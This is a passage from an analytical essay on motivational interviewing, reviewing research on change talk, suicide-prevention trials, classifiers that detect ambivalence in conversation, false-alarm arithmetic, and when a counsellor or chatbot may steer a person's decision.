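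| Higher proportion of MI-consistent statements and higher proportion of change talk | 0.11 |
| More change talk and less risky behaviour later | about 0 |
| More sustain talk and more risky behaviour later | 0.19 |
| Higher proportion of change talk and less risky behaviour later | 0.16 |

Counsellors who used more MI technique heard more change talk but, contrary to the theory, also more sustain talk. This is partly because longer sessions contain more of both. Magill and colleagues think the rest of the effect is real, because a client who feels accepted will talk about both sides. More technique was also associated with a slightly higher proportion of change talk relative to sustain talk. The number of reflections per question, one of the MITI measures, had no significant link with the proportion of change talk.

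The amount of change talk did not predict who would change. Two drinkers might each make 40 statements in favour of cutting down, while one makes 10 statements against it and the other makes 40. The amount of change talk is the same, but the proportion is 80% for the first drinker and 50% for the second, who is still torn. The proportion also adjusts for session length and how much the client talks.

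Talkative clients also produce more sustain talk, so talkativeness can't explain why sustain talk predicts outcomes on its own. Perhaps clients sometimes offer change talk out of politeness, especially if someone sent them to counselling, whereas telling a counsellor "I'm not going to stop" takes some conviction. This explanation hasn't been established, but *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* reports a similar pattern among harmful drinkers in Goa, India, where reducing sustain talk mattered more than encouraging change talk. The researchers suggest that change talk may matter only when counsellors are more experienced and clients have more severe problems.

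Counting every statement equally may also hide differences between kinds of statement. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, found that some kinds of change and sustain talk predict outcomes better than others, but studies disagree about which kinds. In research from 2003, strong commitment late in a session predicted success a year after drug treatment. Among 54 homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs, commitment did not predict outcomes, but statements that they didn't want to change, or couldn't, strongly predicted less abstinence.

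Even the links that held up are weak. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in outcomes. Multiplying the two links between proportions gives a rough estimate that a counsellor's technique would correlate with the client's later behaviour at only about 0.02 by this route. This suggests that most of MI's effect comes from something else. Magill and colleagues also conclude that more must be happening in sessions than the theory covers. Empathy, the obvious candidate, did not predict outcomes either, but nearly all the therapists in these trials were rated as good at it, so there was little variation to study.

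Correlations also can't show that change talk caused the change in behaviour. Someone who has nearly decided to drink less will probably say so and then drink less, whatever the counsellor does. A client who offers plenty of change talk also makes it easier for the counsellor to reflect it, so the client may be influencing the counsellor.

Experiments provide better evidence. Miller and Rose cite studies in which counsellors increased change talk by using MI, so the talk does not only reflect how ready the client already was. They also describe a New Zealand trial in which one group of people dependent on alcohol received MI and another received equally warm counselling in which the counsellor did not steer. After six months, the MI group had significantly lower rates of heavy drinking, while the group with unsteered counselling did no better than people who had only the usual treatment.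 Evoking was the main difference between the two kinds of counselling, so this trial supports the causal claim more directly than any of the correlations, although it is only one trial and covers only alcohol dependence.

A study of HIV medication is closer to the lithium case and less encouraging. Hogan, Catley and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, coded one session for each of 62 patients, whose pill bottles recorded every opening. Patients whose counsellors used more MI technique produced more change talk and more sustain talk, but change talk made up a smaller share of the total. Neither the technique nor the talk predicted any change in how punctually patients took their pills the following week. Half of the patients were already taking at least 86% of their doses on time, which left little room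 for improvement, and people also miss doses for reasons unrelated to motivation.

### Trials with suicidal people

With a suicidal client, a counsellor has to decide what the "change" is. "I can't take this pain any more" counts as sustain talk if the change is staying alive, but it may count as change talk if the change is getting help, because the pain is a reason to see someone.

The psychologist Peter Britton and colleagues adapted motivational interviewing (MI) for American veterans in psychiatric hospitals. Janssen and colleagues describe the Britton team's 2012 pilot as a sign that MI can directly influence the motivation for suicide. But the pilot had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often ease during a hospital stay anyway.

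The randomised trial that followed, *Motivational Interviewing to Address Suicidal Ideation* (2020), included 132 hospitalised veterans with suicidal thoughts. Britton and colleagues assigned them to usual care alone, usual care plus MI that first explored their ambivalence and then tried to resolve it, or usual care plus a revised version of MI that concentrated on resolving it. Both versions had two sessions in hospital and one by telephone.

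Suicidal thoughts declined in all three groups over six months, and the groups did not differ significantly. Veterans who had received MI were 41% less likely to report suicidal thoughts at six months, but a difference of that size can arise by chance in such a small trial. Usual care was also hard to improve on because it included medication, family counselling and safety planning.

Exploratory analyses suggested that the revised version might be better. That would fit the decisional balance trials and count against the advice of Teismann and colleagues to explore a suicidal person's reasons for dying as thoroughly as their reasons for living. But the evidence is weak, because the analyses were exploratory and the trial found no clear overall effect. What therapists learn from the reasons for dying may also help in ways that a measure of suicidal thoughts over six months doesn't capture.

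The Dutch helpline trial is closer to chatbot use, because visitors typed to a stranger, usually for less than an hour. Janssen and colleagues studied the crisis chat of 113 Suicide Prevention, where counsellors normally follow a Five-Phase Model in which they build rapport, clarify the visitor's story, set a goal, work on it and close the conversation. The researchers collected results from these ordinary chats, trained the same counsellors in MI through about seven hours of workshops and optional weekly coaching, and then collected results again. In total, 756 visitors rated their suicidal urges and eight other risk factors on seven-point scales before and after the chat.

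Visitors felt better after both kinds of chat. In the usual chats, the urge to die by suicide fell by about 1.5 points. The difference between the methods was β = 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.30, so the methods are unlikely to differ by more than about a third of a point. They did not differ significantly on any other measure either.

The design leaves some room for error. The researchers did not assign visitors to a method at random, and the MI chats took place later, in a different season. The analysis included only a small fraction of the 14,419 people who used the helpline during the study. The final questionnaire was voluntary, and satisfied visitors may have been more willing to fill it in. The researchers also did not follow up with visitors, so they would have missed someone who left the chat feeling no better but called their doctor the next day.

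Janssen and colleagues think MI made no difference because the counsellors evoked too little change talk. About 93% of their scored statements were consistent with MI, and the counsellors met the beginner thresholds for open questions and complex reflections, though they made only about one reflection for every two questions. But change talk made up only 40% of the visitors' combined change and sustain talk in the paper's table, or 48% in its text, against a benchmark of 78%. The researchers point to the short training, counsellors who skipped most of the coaching, and the slowness of chat, which left little time to evoke change talk once visitors had described their distress. They argue that MI without change talk is nearly the same as the usual method. They add that the MITI would not have revealed this problem, because it would have shown only that the counsellors were using the right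 techniques.

If they are right, the trial hardly tested MI. Their explanation is plausible but has gaps. The 78% benchmark comes from research on drinking, and Janssen and colleagues concede that it may not suit people in an emergency. A low proportion of change talk may reflect the visitors' desperation more than the counsellors' skill. The researchers had coded the MI chats and had ratings from before and after each one, yet they did not report whether visitors who produced more change talk improved more. The correlations from Magill and colleagues also give little reason to expect that a higher proportion would have helped much.

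It is also possible that MI adds little to a conversation that is already good. The helpline's usual method includes rapport and a shared goal, as MI does. Long, Lau and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening*. Across the 11 trials they pooled, MI raised screening rates compared with leaflets, reminders or usual care. But in three trials that compared it with another kind of individual telephone counselling, in which a computer helped tailor what the caller said, MI did no better. In one of these, 18.5% of people completed a test after MI and 23.8% after the tailored call, a difference that could be due to chance. Persuading someone to take a bowel cancer test is far easier than helping someone who wants to die, but these results show that much of MI's apparent benefit can depend on what it is compared with.

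So far, nobody has shown that MI reduces suicidal thoughts more than another competent conversation does, but it still might, since the veterans' trial was small and the Dutch counsellors did little evoking. MI may be more useful for helping a suicidal person take a particular step. Janssen and colleagues cite two randomised trials as evidence that it can motivate people to use a safety plan or start mental health care. Encouraging such a step also seems a more realistic aim for a single chat. A larger trial of Britton's revised version in 470 veterans should give a clearer answer about suicidal thoughts and will also measure the risk of suicide attempts. Tundra Space's *Motivational Interviewing to Address Suicidal Ideation for Veterans at High Risk*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists it as active but no longer recruiting.

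## How a model can recognise ambivalence in a conversation

A counsellor who practises motivational interviewing listens for a client's change talk and sustain talk, and uses them to choose the next question. A chatbot has to pick out the same statements from typed text, usually without an agreed goal for the conversation. Researchers have built software that does parts of this task, mostly to grade human counsellors.

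### What the model receives and what it should return

The model receives the user's latest message and the conversation before it. The simplest output is a single label of change talk, sustain talk or neutral. The model can also rate the strength of each side of the decision separately, much as clinicians rate the wish to live and the wish to die. Either way, it first has to work out which decision the person is torn about, because a chatbot user may mention lithium, a job offer and a sister within ten minutes, whereas a counselling session on smoking has one topic.

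The lithium message contains both sides, so a single label can't describe it. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025), a University of Toronto thesis, presents AutoMISC, which splits each turn into single thoughts, or utterances, before labelling them. But to compare the results with a dataset that has one label per turn, Ali had to merge each turn's labels by majority vote, and counted ties as change talk. Under that rule, a message with one statement for change and one against is labelled change talk, and the label doesn't show the ambivalence.

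Splitting messages doesn't help when the person wavers across turns. Suppose the lithium writer's first message is about feeling flat, and a model rates it 8 for stopping and 0 against. Half an hour later they describe the three weeks their sister slept on the floor, and the model rates that message 1 for stopping and 7 against. On Griffin's index the two messages score −4 and −2, so neither looks ambivalent. If the model keeps the highest rating for each side over the whole conversation, the ratings are 8 and 7 and the index is 6.5.

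Keeping the highest ratings is also flawed, because someone who wanted to stop last month but has since changed their mind would look ambivalent. The model therefore needs the statements and their order as well as the two numbers. *A baseline for self-state identification and classification in mental health data* (Kim, 2025) uses a similar method within single Reddit posts. A language model picks out the relevant sentences and labels each one as evidence of an adaptive or a maladaptive state of mind, so one post can contain evidence of both.

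Ali scores each client utterance from −2 (a commitment not to change) to +2 (a commitment to change), then fits a straight line through the scores in order to show where the client is heading. Among 106 smokers who talked to a counselling chatbot, a steeper upward line was weakly correlated (0.28) with a larger gain in confidence about quitting one week later. Among 93 smokers who used another version, the correlation was 0.20, which could be due to chance. The slope can't detect ambivalence on its own, because someone who swings between +2 and −2 can have the same flat line as someone who never talks about smoking.

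Moving back and forth between motivational states may be a good sign. In *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models*, clients in high-quality sessions did this, while clients in poor sessions tended to stay resistant. So a chatbot shouldn't treat every return of sustain talk as a failure.

### How accurately classifiers label what people say

In *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the MI chats from the Dutch helpline trial. The 253 chats contained 23,982 messages, 11,857 of them from visitors. Human coders had labelled each visitor message as a question, neutral, change talk or sustain talk. The researchers fine-tuned BERTje, a language model pretrained on Dutch text, on 80% of the messages and kept 10% for the final test.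 BERTje chose the same label as the coders 70% of the time. Always guessing the most common label would have been right about 41% of the time.

Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and a statistic called kappa (κ) corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the coders and the model use each label. The published figures imply a value of about 0.33, so κ = (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55, a little over half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This may overstate the classifier's performance, because the researchers divided the data by message instead of by chat. The model had probably trained on other messages from the same visitors.

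The results also differed by label. Researchers usually report them as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's uses of a label that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). A perfect score is 1. BERTje scored 0.74 for sustain talk, 0.66 for change talk and 0.61 for neutral messages, and its most common mistake was to find motivation in neutral messages. Some simpler models in the study relied on negative words to identify sustain talk. Such a model could misread "I don't want to do that to her again", the lithium writer's strongest reason for caution.

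AutoMISC needs no training data of its own. Ali gave GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, written instructions based on a standard MI coding manual. On 241 client utterances from ten stop-smoking conversations, it reached a macro F1 of 0.87 for change talk, sustain talk and neutral talk. Macro F1 averages the scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. With 17 finer labels, which separate desire from ability or need, for example, macro F1 fell to 0.41. Ali had used the same ten conversations to refine the instructions and choose the settings, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

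A comparison with AnnoMI, a public set of 133 MI conversations that practitioners had labelled, is a harder test. Kappa was 0.51 over 4,817 client turns:

| Label in AnnoMI | AutoMISC: change talk | AutoMISC: sustain talk | AutoMISC: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk | 703 | 36 | 224 |
| Sustain talk | 16 | 234 | 105 |
| Neutral | 458 | 275 | 2,766 |

Both sets of labels put the client on a side in 989 turns, and they disagreed about which side in only 52 of those, about 5%. Nearly all the other disagreements were over whether the client had taken a side. The two datasets follow different coding rules, which explains some of this, but the Dutch classifier made the same kind of mistake. A chatbot built on such a classifier would seldom confuse a reason for stopping lithium with a reason for staying on it. It would more often mistake a passing remark for a reason, or miss a reason the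 client gave.

Ali found that showing the model more of the earlier conversation did not improve the client labels, and suggests that a statement's direction is usually clear from the statement alone. That is plausible when everyone knows the topic is smoking, but less likely in an open-ended chat, where "I keep thinking about last time" could refer to many things.

Typed text also leaves out the voice. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (Han, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters, using recordings of five sessions in which college students talked about their drinking. For each of 898 client utterances, a model that accepts audio gave twelve answers to four prompts, and the majority answer became the label. Accuracy was 50.7% from the transcript alone, 52.6% from the audio alone and 54.7% from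 both. Labelling every utterance neutral would have been 44% accurate. The voice seems to help a little, but five sessions are too few to say how much.

These scores are well below Ali's, perhaps because the model received each utterance without the surrounding conversation. Han and colleagues also note that models can make mistakes without the detailed rules that human coders follow. For instance, one student remarked that drinking during the week spoils the next day's classes. Coders often count such a remark as change talk, but the system labelled it neutral.

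One of the four prompts instructed the model to score the evidence for each label separately before choosing one. Removing this prompt hurt performance more than removing any other, lowering macro F1 from 46.4% to 40.8%. This result gives some support for asking a model to rate both sides, although Han and colleagues' system kept only the label it chose. They note that one utterance can contain weak signs of both change talk and sustain talk.

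### Detecting ambivalence directly

Other researchers train models to detect ambivalence directly, rather than through change talk. Most of them use a dataset that González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) describe in *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*. It contains 1,427 short videos in which 300 people in Canada answer questions, such as one about something they enjoy but wish they would stop doing. Experts marked the moments when each speaker seemed ambivalent or hesitant, which lasted about four seconds on average. When three experts rated the same small sample of videos, their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on whether a video contained such a moment and 0.41 on when it occurred.

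In most of this work, words are the most useful clue, which is encouraging for a chatbot that only sees text. Ryumina, Markitantov and colleagues (2026), in *Team RAS in 11th ABAW Competition*, reached a macro F1 of 74.2% from the transcript alone and 78.2% after adding the voice, the face and the surroundings. But in *Solution for 10th Competition on Ambivalence/Hesitancy (AH) Video Recognition Challenge* (2026), the voice worked best when each channel was used alone. Results can also drop on new data. *CF-Net* (2026) reports that one competing system scored 0.830 on the videos used to check it during development and 0.714 on the test videos.

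*Conflict-Aware Multimodal Fusion for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (Bekhouche, Telli and colleagues, 2026) found that systems relying mainly on text too often detect ambivalence that isn't there. Hedging words may be part of the reason, since people also say "maybe" when they lack information or want to be polite. The dataset also gives ambivalence and hesitancy the same label. Its questions are about hobbies, chores and procrastination, so a good score doesn't show that a model would recognise ambivalence about suicide or stopping a medicine.

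### From the chatbots of 2024 to newer models

All of these systems had instructions or training to look for mixed motives, whereas an ordinary chatbot has to notice them while doing something else. Bak and Chin (2024), in *The potential and limitations of large language models*, tested ChatGPT, Google Bard and Llama 2 with 25 written scenarios combining five health topics with five stages of readiness to change. The chatbots gave suitable information to people who had already set a goal. For people who were resisting change or still ambivalent, the replies covered only 20% to 30% of what the underlying theory recommends for helping them move towards change.

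Chin thought the chatbots failed because people phrase their questions much the same way at every stage, according to *Study*, a University of Illinois News Bureau article about this research. Someone who asks about exercise may have signed up at a gym or may only be wondering whether to bother. But Bak and Chin judged recognition from the replies, so a chatbot that detected the hesitation and still recommended a gym would have counted as failing to recognise it.

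Those three chatbots are long out of date, and newer models do better when told what to look for. GPT-4.1's labels in the Toronto work are one example. In the study of session quality, GPT-4o labelled client statements with an accuracy of 0.74. Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) returned to the problem in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, giving an open model the role of an MI counsellor and sample exchanges with ambivalent clients. After talking to it, ambivalent people reported stronger intentions to change their diet soon, although their knowledge and perceptions stayed the same. The researchers had designed the prompt for ambivalent users, so the model didn't have to recognise their ambivalence itself.

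Newer models can still miss what people only imply. *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 clinical vignettes: 20 about distress without suicidal thoughts, 20 about suicidal thoughts without a plan and 20 about imminent risk. The model acknowledged risk and offered crisis resources more often as the danger rose, but it failed to recognise suicidal thoughts in one vignette that only hinted at them. One failure in a pilot study is weak evidence of how often this happens. The failure is still relevant to recognising ambivalence, because the young people on the New Zealand text helpline were often indirect too.

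### Risk that shows only over time

Some danger becomes clear only when messages are read together. A person might write on Monday that their family would be better off without them, and on Thursday ask for help with a letter giving away their belongings. If the model has no record of Monday's message, the letter looks like an ordinary request.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes a model trained for safety reasoning that writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context when deciding how to reply, for instance whether to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or direct the person to help.

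The company tested the changes on difficult conversations that it had designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests used constructed conversations, and OpenAI gave no figures for what happened to real users.

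In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a wrong note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, which is reassuring but doesn't measure how often the system wrongly treats someone as being at risk.

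The method covers only one side of ambivalence, because OpenAI describes notes about danger but doesn't mention recording what holds a person back. A note that on Monday someone wanted to die would be more useful if it added that they also wanted to see their daughter finish school. The method is also limited to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the notes would probably leave out the lithium writer's memory of their sister. Extending them to cases like this would mean storing more private information about many more people.

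### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's 2025 estimate for suicidal planning or intent, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The last two figures are assumptions, since OpenAI has not published them. Among one million users:

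- 1,500 are at risk, and the detector flags 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 are not at risk, and the detector flags 9,985 of them.
- The detector flags 11,335 people in all, and 1,350 / 11,335 is about 12%.

So about 88% of the flagged users are not at risk, and the detector still misses 150 people who are. For half of the flags to be right, it could flag no more than about 0.14% of users who are not at risk.

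The same arithmetic applies to published scores for detecting ambivalence. *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention* (Gu, Luo and Guo, 2026) reports 75% precision and 81% recall on the Canadian videos. Of the test videos, 61% contained ambivalence or hesitancy, and the figures imply that the system also flagged about 42% of the videos that didn't. At the same detection rates, if only 5% of messages to a chatbot were ambivalent, about 9% of the flags would be right. Gu and colleagues also warn against treating pauses as proof of ambivalence, because people pause to plan what to say.

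The harm from a false alarm depends on what the chatbot does next. Suppose a user writes that a relative's funeral "nearly finished me", and the chatbot responds with a crisis script that gives a helpline number and advises them to contact someone they trust. A grieving person may feel misread and write less openly next time. They also lose the help they asked for if the script replaces it. In the example above, about seven people would receive the script needlessly for each person at risk. A developer could reasonably accept that ratio for suicide, where missing someone can be fatal, but it is much harder to justify for every sign of doubt about a medicine or a marriage.

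Developers can set a detector's sensitivity according to the consequences of a false alarm, as in Ali's stop-smoking chatbot. One component checks the chatbot's replies for potential harm before the user sees them. The team made it very sensitive because a false alarm only means that the chatbot has to write another reply. A second component detects participants who steer the conversation away from smoking. Being flagged could lead to their exclusion from the study data, so the team tuned this component not to flag doubtful cases.

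A tentative question also does little harm if the chatbot is wrong about the ambivalence. The chatbot could say to the user who wrote about stopping lithium, "You mentioned your sister. Does what happened last time make you unsure about stopping?" If the user only mentioned her to explain the history, they can say so and carry on. The question should refer to something the user wrote, since guessing at an unspoken worry could plant one. Asking such questions every few messages would become tiresome and perhaps intrusive.

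The user's answer is also new evidence. Suppose the chatbot gently asks all 11,335 flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide, and 80% of those at risk say something that confirms it, compared with 5% of the others (these rates are also made up). That leaves 1,080 people at risk and about 499 who are not, so 68% of the remaining flags are correct, up from 12%. But the other 270 people at risk have denied it or changed the subject, so the chatbot should stay alert after a "no".

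Asking first makes sense only while the signs are weak. If someone says they have decided to die and are about to act, the chatbot should offer crisis help immediately.

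## When a counsellor or a model may take a side

A model that has recognised someone's ambivalence still has to decide whether to favour one side of it. Counsellors who practise MI face the same choice, and William Miller, who introduced the method, wants them to make it consciously. In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, Miller (2012) distinguishes equanimity, which means not pushing the client or playing the expert, from equipoise, a deliberate decision not to steer towards either option. He wants counsellors to maintain equanimity in every session, even when they steer, because the decision remains the client's. Counsellors can choose equipoise even when they have a firm private opinion.

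Miller's examples range from decisions he would stay out of to ones where he feels he has to steer. He thinks a counsellor has no business tipping the balance when a client is deciding whether to have children. He is "a little more swayed" by a teenager deciding whether to use condoms. He is inclined to steer a man who injects a dangerous mixture of drugs, a drunk driver, a soldier who gambles with his own life, and a sex offender contemplating new victims. *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?* (Miller, 2013) adds adopting children, joining a clinical trial and donating a kidney to the decisions that call for neutrality. Miller and Rose also recommend equipoise when a clinician presents a cancer patient with the available treatments, but not when a client's behaviour is life-threatening. They expect clinicians to disagree about the cases in between, which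 probably include the lithium decision.

Miller likes a test that his colleague Terri Moyers devised. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works on her feet ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, then asks whether she would be content for the counsellor to have no opinion about this client's decision. She probably would if the client were deciding whether to have children, but not if he were planning to drive home drunk. Counsellors can use the test to remember that other people have a stake in some choices. It works badly where the public is divided, because a waitress with strong views on abortion might want every pregnant client steered the same way.

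Staying neutral also takes skill. The psychologist Carl Rogers, who founded client-centred counselling, believed that he let clients find their own direction. In 1966 Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Rogers's sessions and found that he encouraged some kinds of statement more than others, which Rogers denied. Miller's remedy is a decisional balance, in which the counsellor gives both sides equal attention in every question, affirmation, reflection and summary. He concedes there is little experimental evidence that this helps people choose or spares them regret. If a chatbot's training examples happened to treat stopping a medicine as a mistake, it might likewise favour one side in millions of conversations without any developer intending it.

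### The argument from irreversibility

The main justification for taking a side starts from the premise that the person already holds the protective reasons. The person who wrote about lithium mentioned their sister without being asked, so a question about her doesn't bring in someone else's values. But the flatness, a reason on the other side, is also their own, so this premise alone can't favour either side.

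To break the tie, the argument has to assume that one option can't be undone, whereas someone who waits can still act next month. It also assumes that the person's present preference may not last. If it were certain to last, waiting would only prolong whatever they want to escape. Together, these premises support helping the person to wait and drawing out the reasons they already have for waiting.

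A simple condition shows when a delay is worth its cost. Let c be the cost of the delay, q the chance that the person's preference reverses during it, and L the loss from having acted on a preference that would have reversed. The delay costs c whatever happens, and with probability q it prevents L. On average it is worthwhile when:

q × L > c

Suppose a suicidal person who survives would have 30 more years, or about 1,560 weeks, that they would be glad to have lived. If each of those weeks counts as 1, L = 1,560. Suppose also that another week in their present state is ten times as bad as a good week is good, so c = 10. Waiting a week is then worthwhile if q, the chance of a reversal that week, is greater than 10 / 1,560, or about 0.6%. If q is 2%, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 1,560 = 31.2, about three times the harm of waiting.

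Follow-up studies suggest that suicidal wishes often pass. Seiden (1978), in *Where Are They Now?*, traced 515 people who were stopped from attempting suicide at a public site in California between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002), in *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*, reviewed 90 studies of people who had received medical care after harming themselves, some of whom had not intended to die. In the typical study, 2% had died by suicide after one year and around 7% after more than nine years, but 16% had harmed themselves again within a year and survived.

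These percentages don't measure q directly. Someone can stay alive for decades without ever being glad to be, and Teismann and colleagues cite studies in which most survivors of an attempt were not glad to have survived. The people in Seiden's study may also have been less determined than people nobody stopped, and some probably received treatment afterwards. Most importantly, the studies cover years, while q in the example is the chance of a reversal within one week. Still, the threshold in the example is so low that waiting would be worthwhile even if the percentages greatly overestimated q.

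The more serious problem is that the condition is too easy to meet. If L is this large, a second week's delay will probably be worthwhile when the first ends, and then a third. This reasoning alone could justify delaying a person for life, even someone who has considered the matter for years and has no doubts left. The condition can show that a delay would probably benefit someone, but not whether anyone else may bring it about, or by what means.

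For the lithium writer, L is smaller and depends on how likely and how damaging a relapse would be. Waiting for an appointment usually means a few more days or weeks of flatness. But if the writer's kidneys are failing, c, the harm from waiting, could be much higher, and they may need urgent medical advice about the drug instead of encouragement to stay on it.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill describes a person about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them. Mill thinks anyone may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the person knows this, Mill allows a warning but not force. He makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

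Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interference with a choice only when it is not substantially voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits interference with a competent adult's voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted only the soft version. He also thought that voluntariness comes in degrees, and that the more dangerous and irrevocable a choice is, the more fully voluntary it needs to be.

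OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's published rules for its models, includes an example that fits the soft version. A user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep wants to fly to Iceland the next day to connect "the final dots". The approved reply points out that the user may be deciding impulsively, and suggests resting and talking to a professional or someone they trust. The reason to slow this person down is that they may be manic, and so not choosing freely. The same concern would apply to the lithium writer if they had hardly slept that week and had never felt better.

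Ambivalence is much weaker evidence than mania that a choice is involuntary. People freely accept jobs abroad while dreading the distance from their parents, and freely agree to operations that terrify them. If ambivalence made a choice involuntary, outsiders could justify interfering with almost every serious decision, in either direction. Someone who reluctantly decides to stay on lithium is as torn as someone who reluctantly decides to stop, yet nobody would treat the decision to stay on it as invalid. This suggests that the objection to stopping rests on a judgement about which choice is better, even though it is presented as a concern about voluntariness.

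The objection rightly rules out restraining someone merely because they are torn, but asking a question uses no force. Mill objected to compelling people for their own good, but he approved of reasoning with them and trying to persuade them. Defenders of taking a side can therefore accept that an ambivalent choice is voluntary. They hold that ambivalence shows the person has reasons worth hearing, and that the protective reasons should get more attention because the choice is irreversible. Feinberg's higher standard for irrevocable choices also supports checking whether the person has really decided.

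This reply works only if the person can ignore the question and still act as they wish. It doesn't justify withholding information or exaggerating a risk, and it is weaker if the person can't tell that the model is steering. It is also of little use when someone has no doubts left, because they have no protective reasons for the model to draw out.

### Hard cases

A terminally ill person's request for assisted dying, where the law allows it, resembles the suicide example, but L and c are very different. L may be a few weeks of life that the person doesn't want, while c may be high if they are in severe pain or could soon lose the mental capacity that the law requires. Oregon's legislature recognised the harm of waiting in 2019, when it let patients skip a 15-day waiting period if they were likely to die before it ended. Doctors also have to check that the request is voluntary, much as soft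 paternalism requires.

Equipoise suits such a request better than evoking reasons to live. But a message like "I'm ill and I want it to be over" could also come from someone with treatable depression, or from someone whose relatives make them feel like a burden. A model should find out which situation the person is in before treating the decision as a medical choice, and should offer crisis help if the person may be about to attempt suicide.

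Delaying chemotherapy can itself be dangerous. If a 25-year-old with Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer that treatment usually cures, wants to wait several months, the delay could cause the irreversible loss. The protective side is then the patient's own reasons for starting soon. For an 80-year-old whose treatment might add a few weeks of life, mostly in hospital, neither option is clearly protective. Either patient might say "I don't want chemo", so a model needs to ask what the doctors expect the treatment to achieve.

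Ending a pregnancy and continuing it are both irreversible, so irreversibility favours neither. Later changes of mind don't show which side would be protective either. Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020), in *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, followed 667 American women who had had abortions. More than half had found the decision difficult, yet an estimated 99% thought five years later that it had been right. In the same project, only about 4% of women whom clinics had turned away still wished after five years that they had had the abortion. Many eligible women declined to take part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but most women in both groups seem to have come to accept what happened.

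Delay also does harm here, because legal time limits pass and abortion becomes medically more complicated. A model should stay in equipoise but mention any deadline early, because the person would lose the choice if an open-ended conversation used up the available time.

Someone with a violent partner may be in danger whether they stay or leave. *Risk factors for femicide in abusive relationships* (Campbell, Webster and colleagues, 2003) found that separation, especially from a controlling partner, was associated with a higher risk of being killed. A model that always encouraged leaving could therefore put someone in greater danger, and one that encouraged waiting could leave them with a partner who is becoming more violent.

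The protective side in this case is the person's wish to be safe, which may support leaving now, leaving later with help, or going somewhere else tonight. The model can draw out that wish and suggest making a plan with a domestic violence service, without telling the person to stay or go. On break-ups, the 2025 Model Spec agrees with OpenAI's August 2025 post. In the Spec's approved reply, the model leaves the decision to the user and asks when things started to change. That is reasonable for an ordinary break-up but would be inadequate if the user were afraid of their partner.

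Trying to stop a user from hurting someone else isn't paternalistic, because it protects the victim. Mill's principle allows even force to prevent harm to others, so a model has no reason to stay neutral. In the Spec's example, a user writes that they want to shoot someone. The approved reply suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional, and OpenAI rates a bare refusal as slightly worse. A model could also ask what has held the user back so far. If they can't name anything, it can offer its own reasons, since the case for stopping them doesn't depend on what they want.

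### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI replaced the 2025 rules on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure built around core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include human agency (strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves) and care (which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected).

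*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage that comes close to the argument from irreversibility. The model should consider how a user might respond if shown overlooked consequences or given a chance to think more carefully. For instance, someone might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise such points, but its forecast of the user's eventual choice does not count as the user's choice. So a high q can justify asking about the sister, but not acting as though the lithium writer had already chosen to continue.

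Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The angry email supports his point. Waiting an hour to send it does almost no harm, so the example doesn't help a model respond to someone whose kidneys may be failing.

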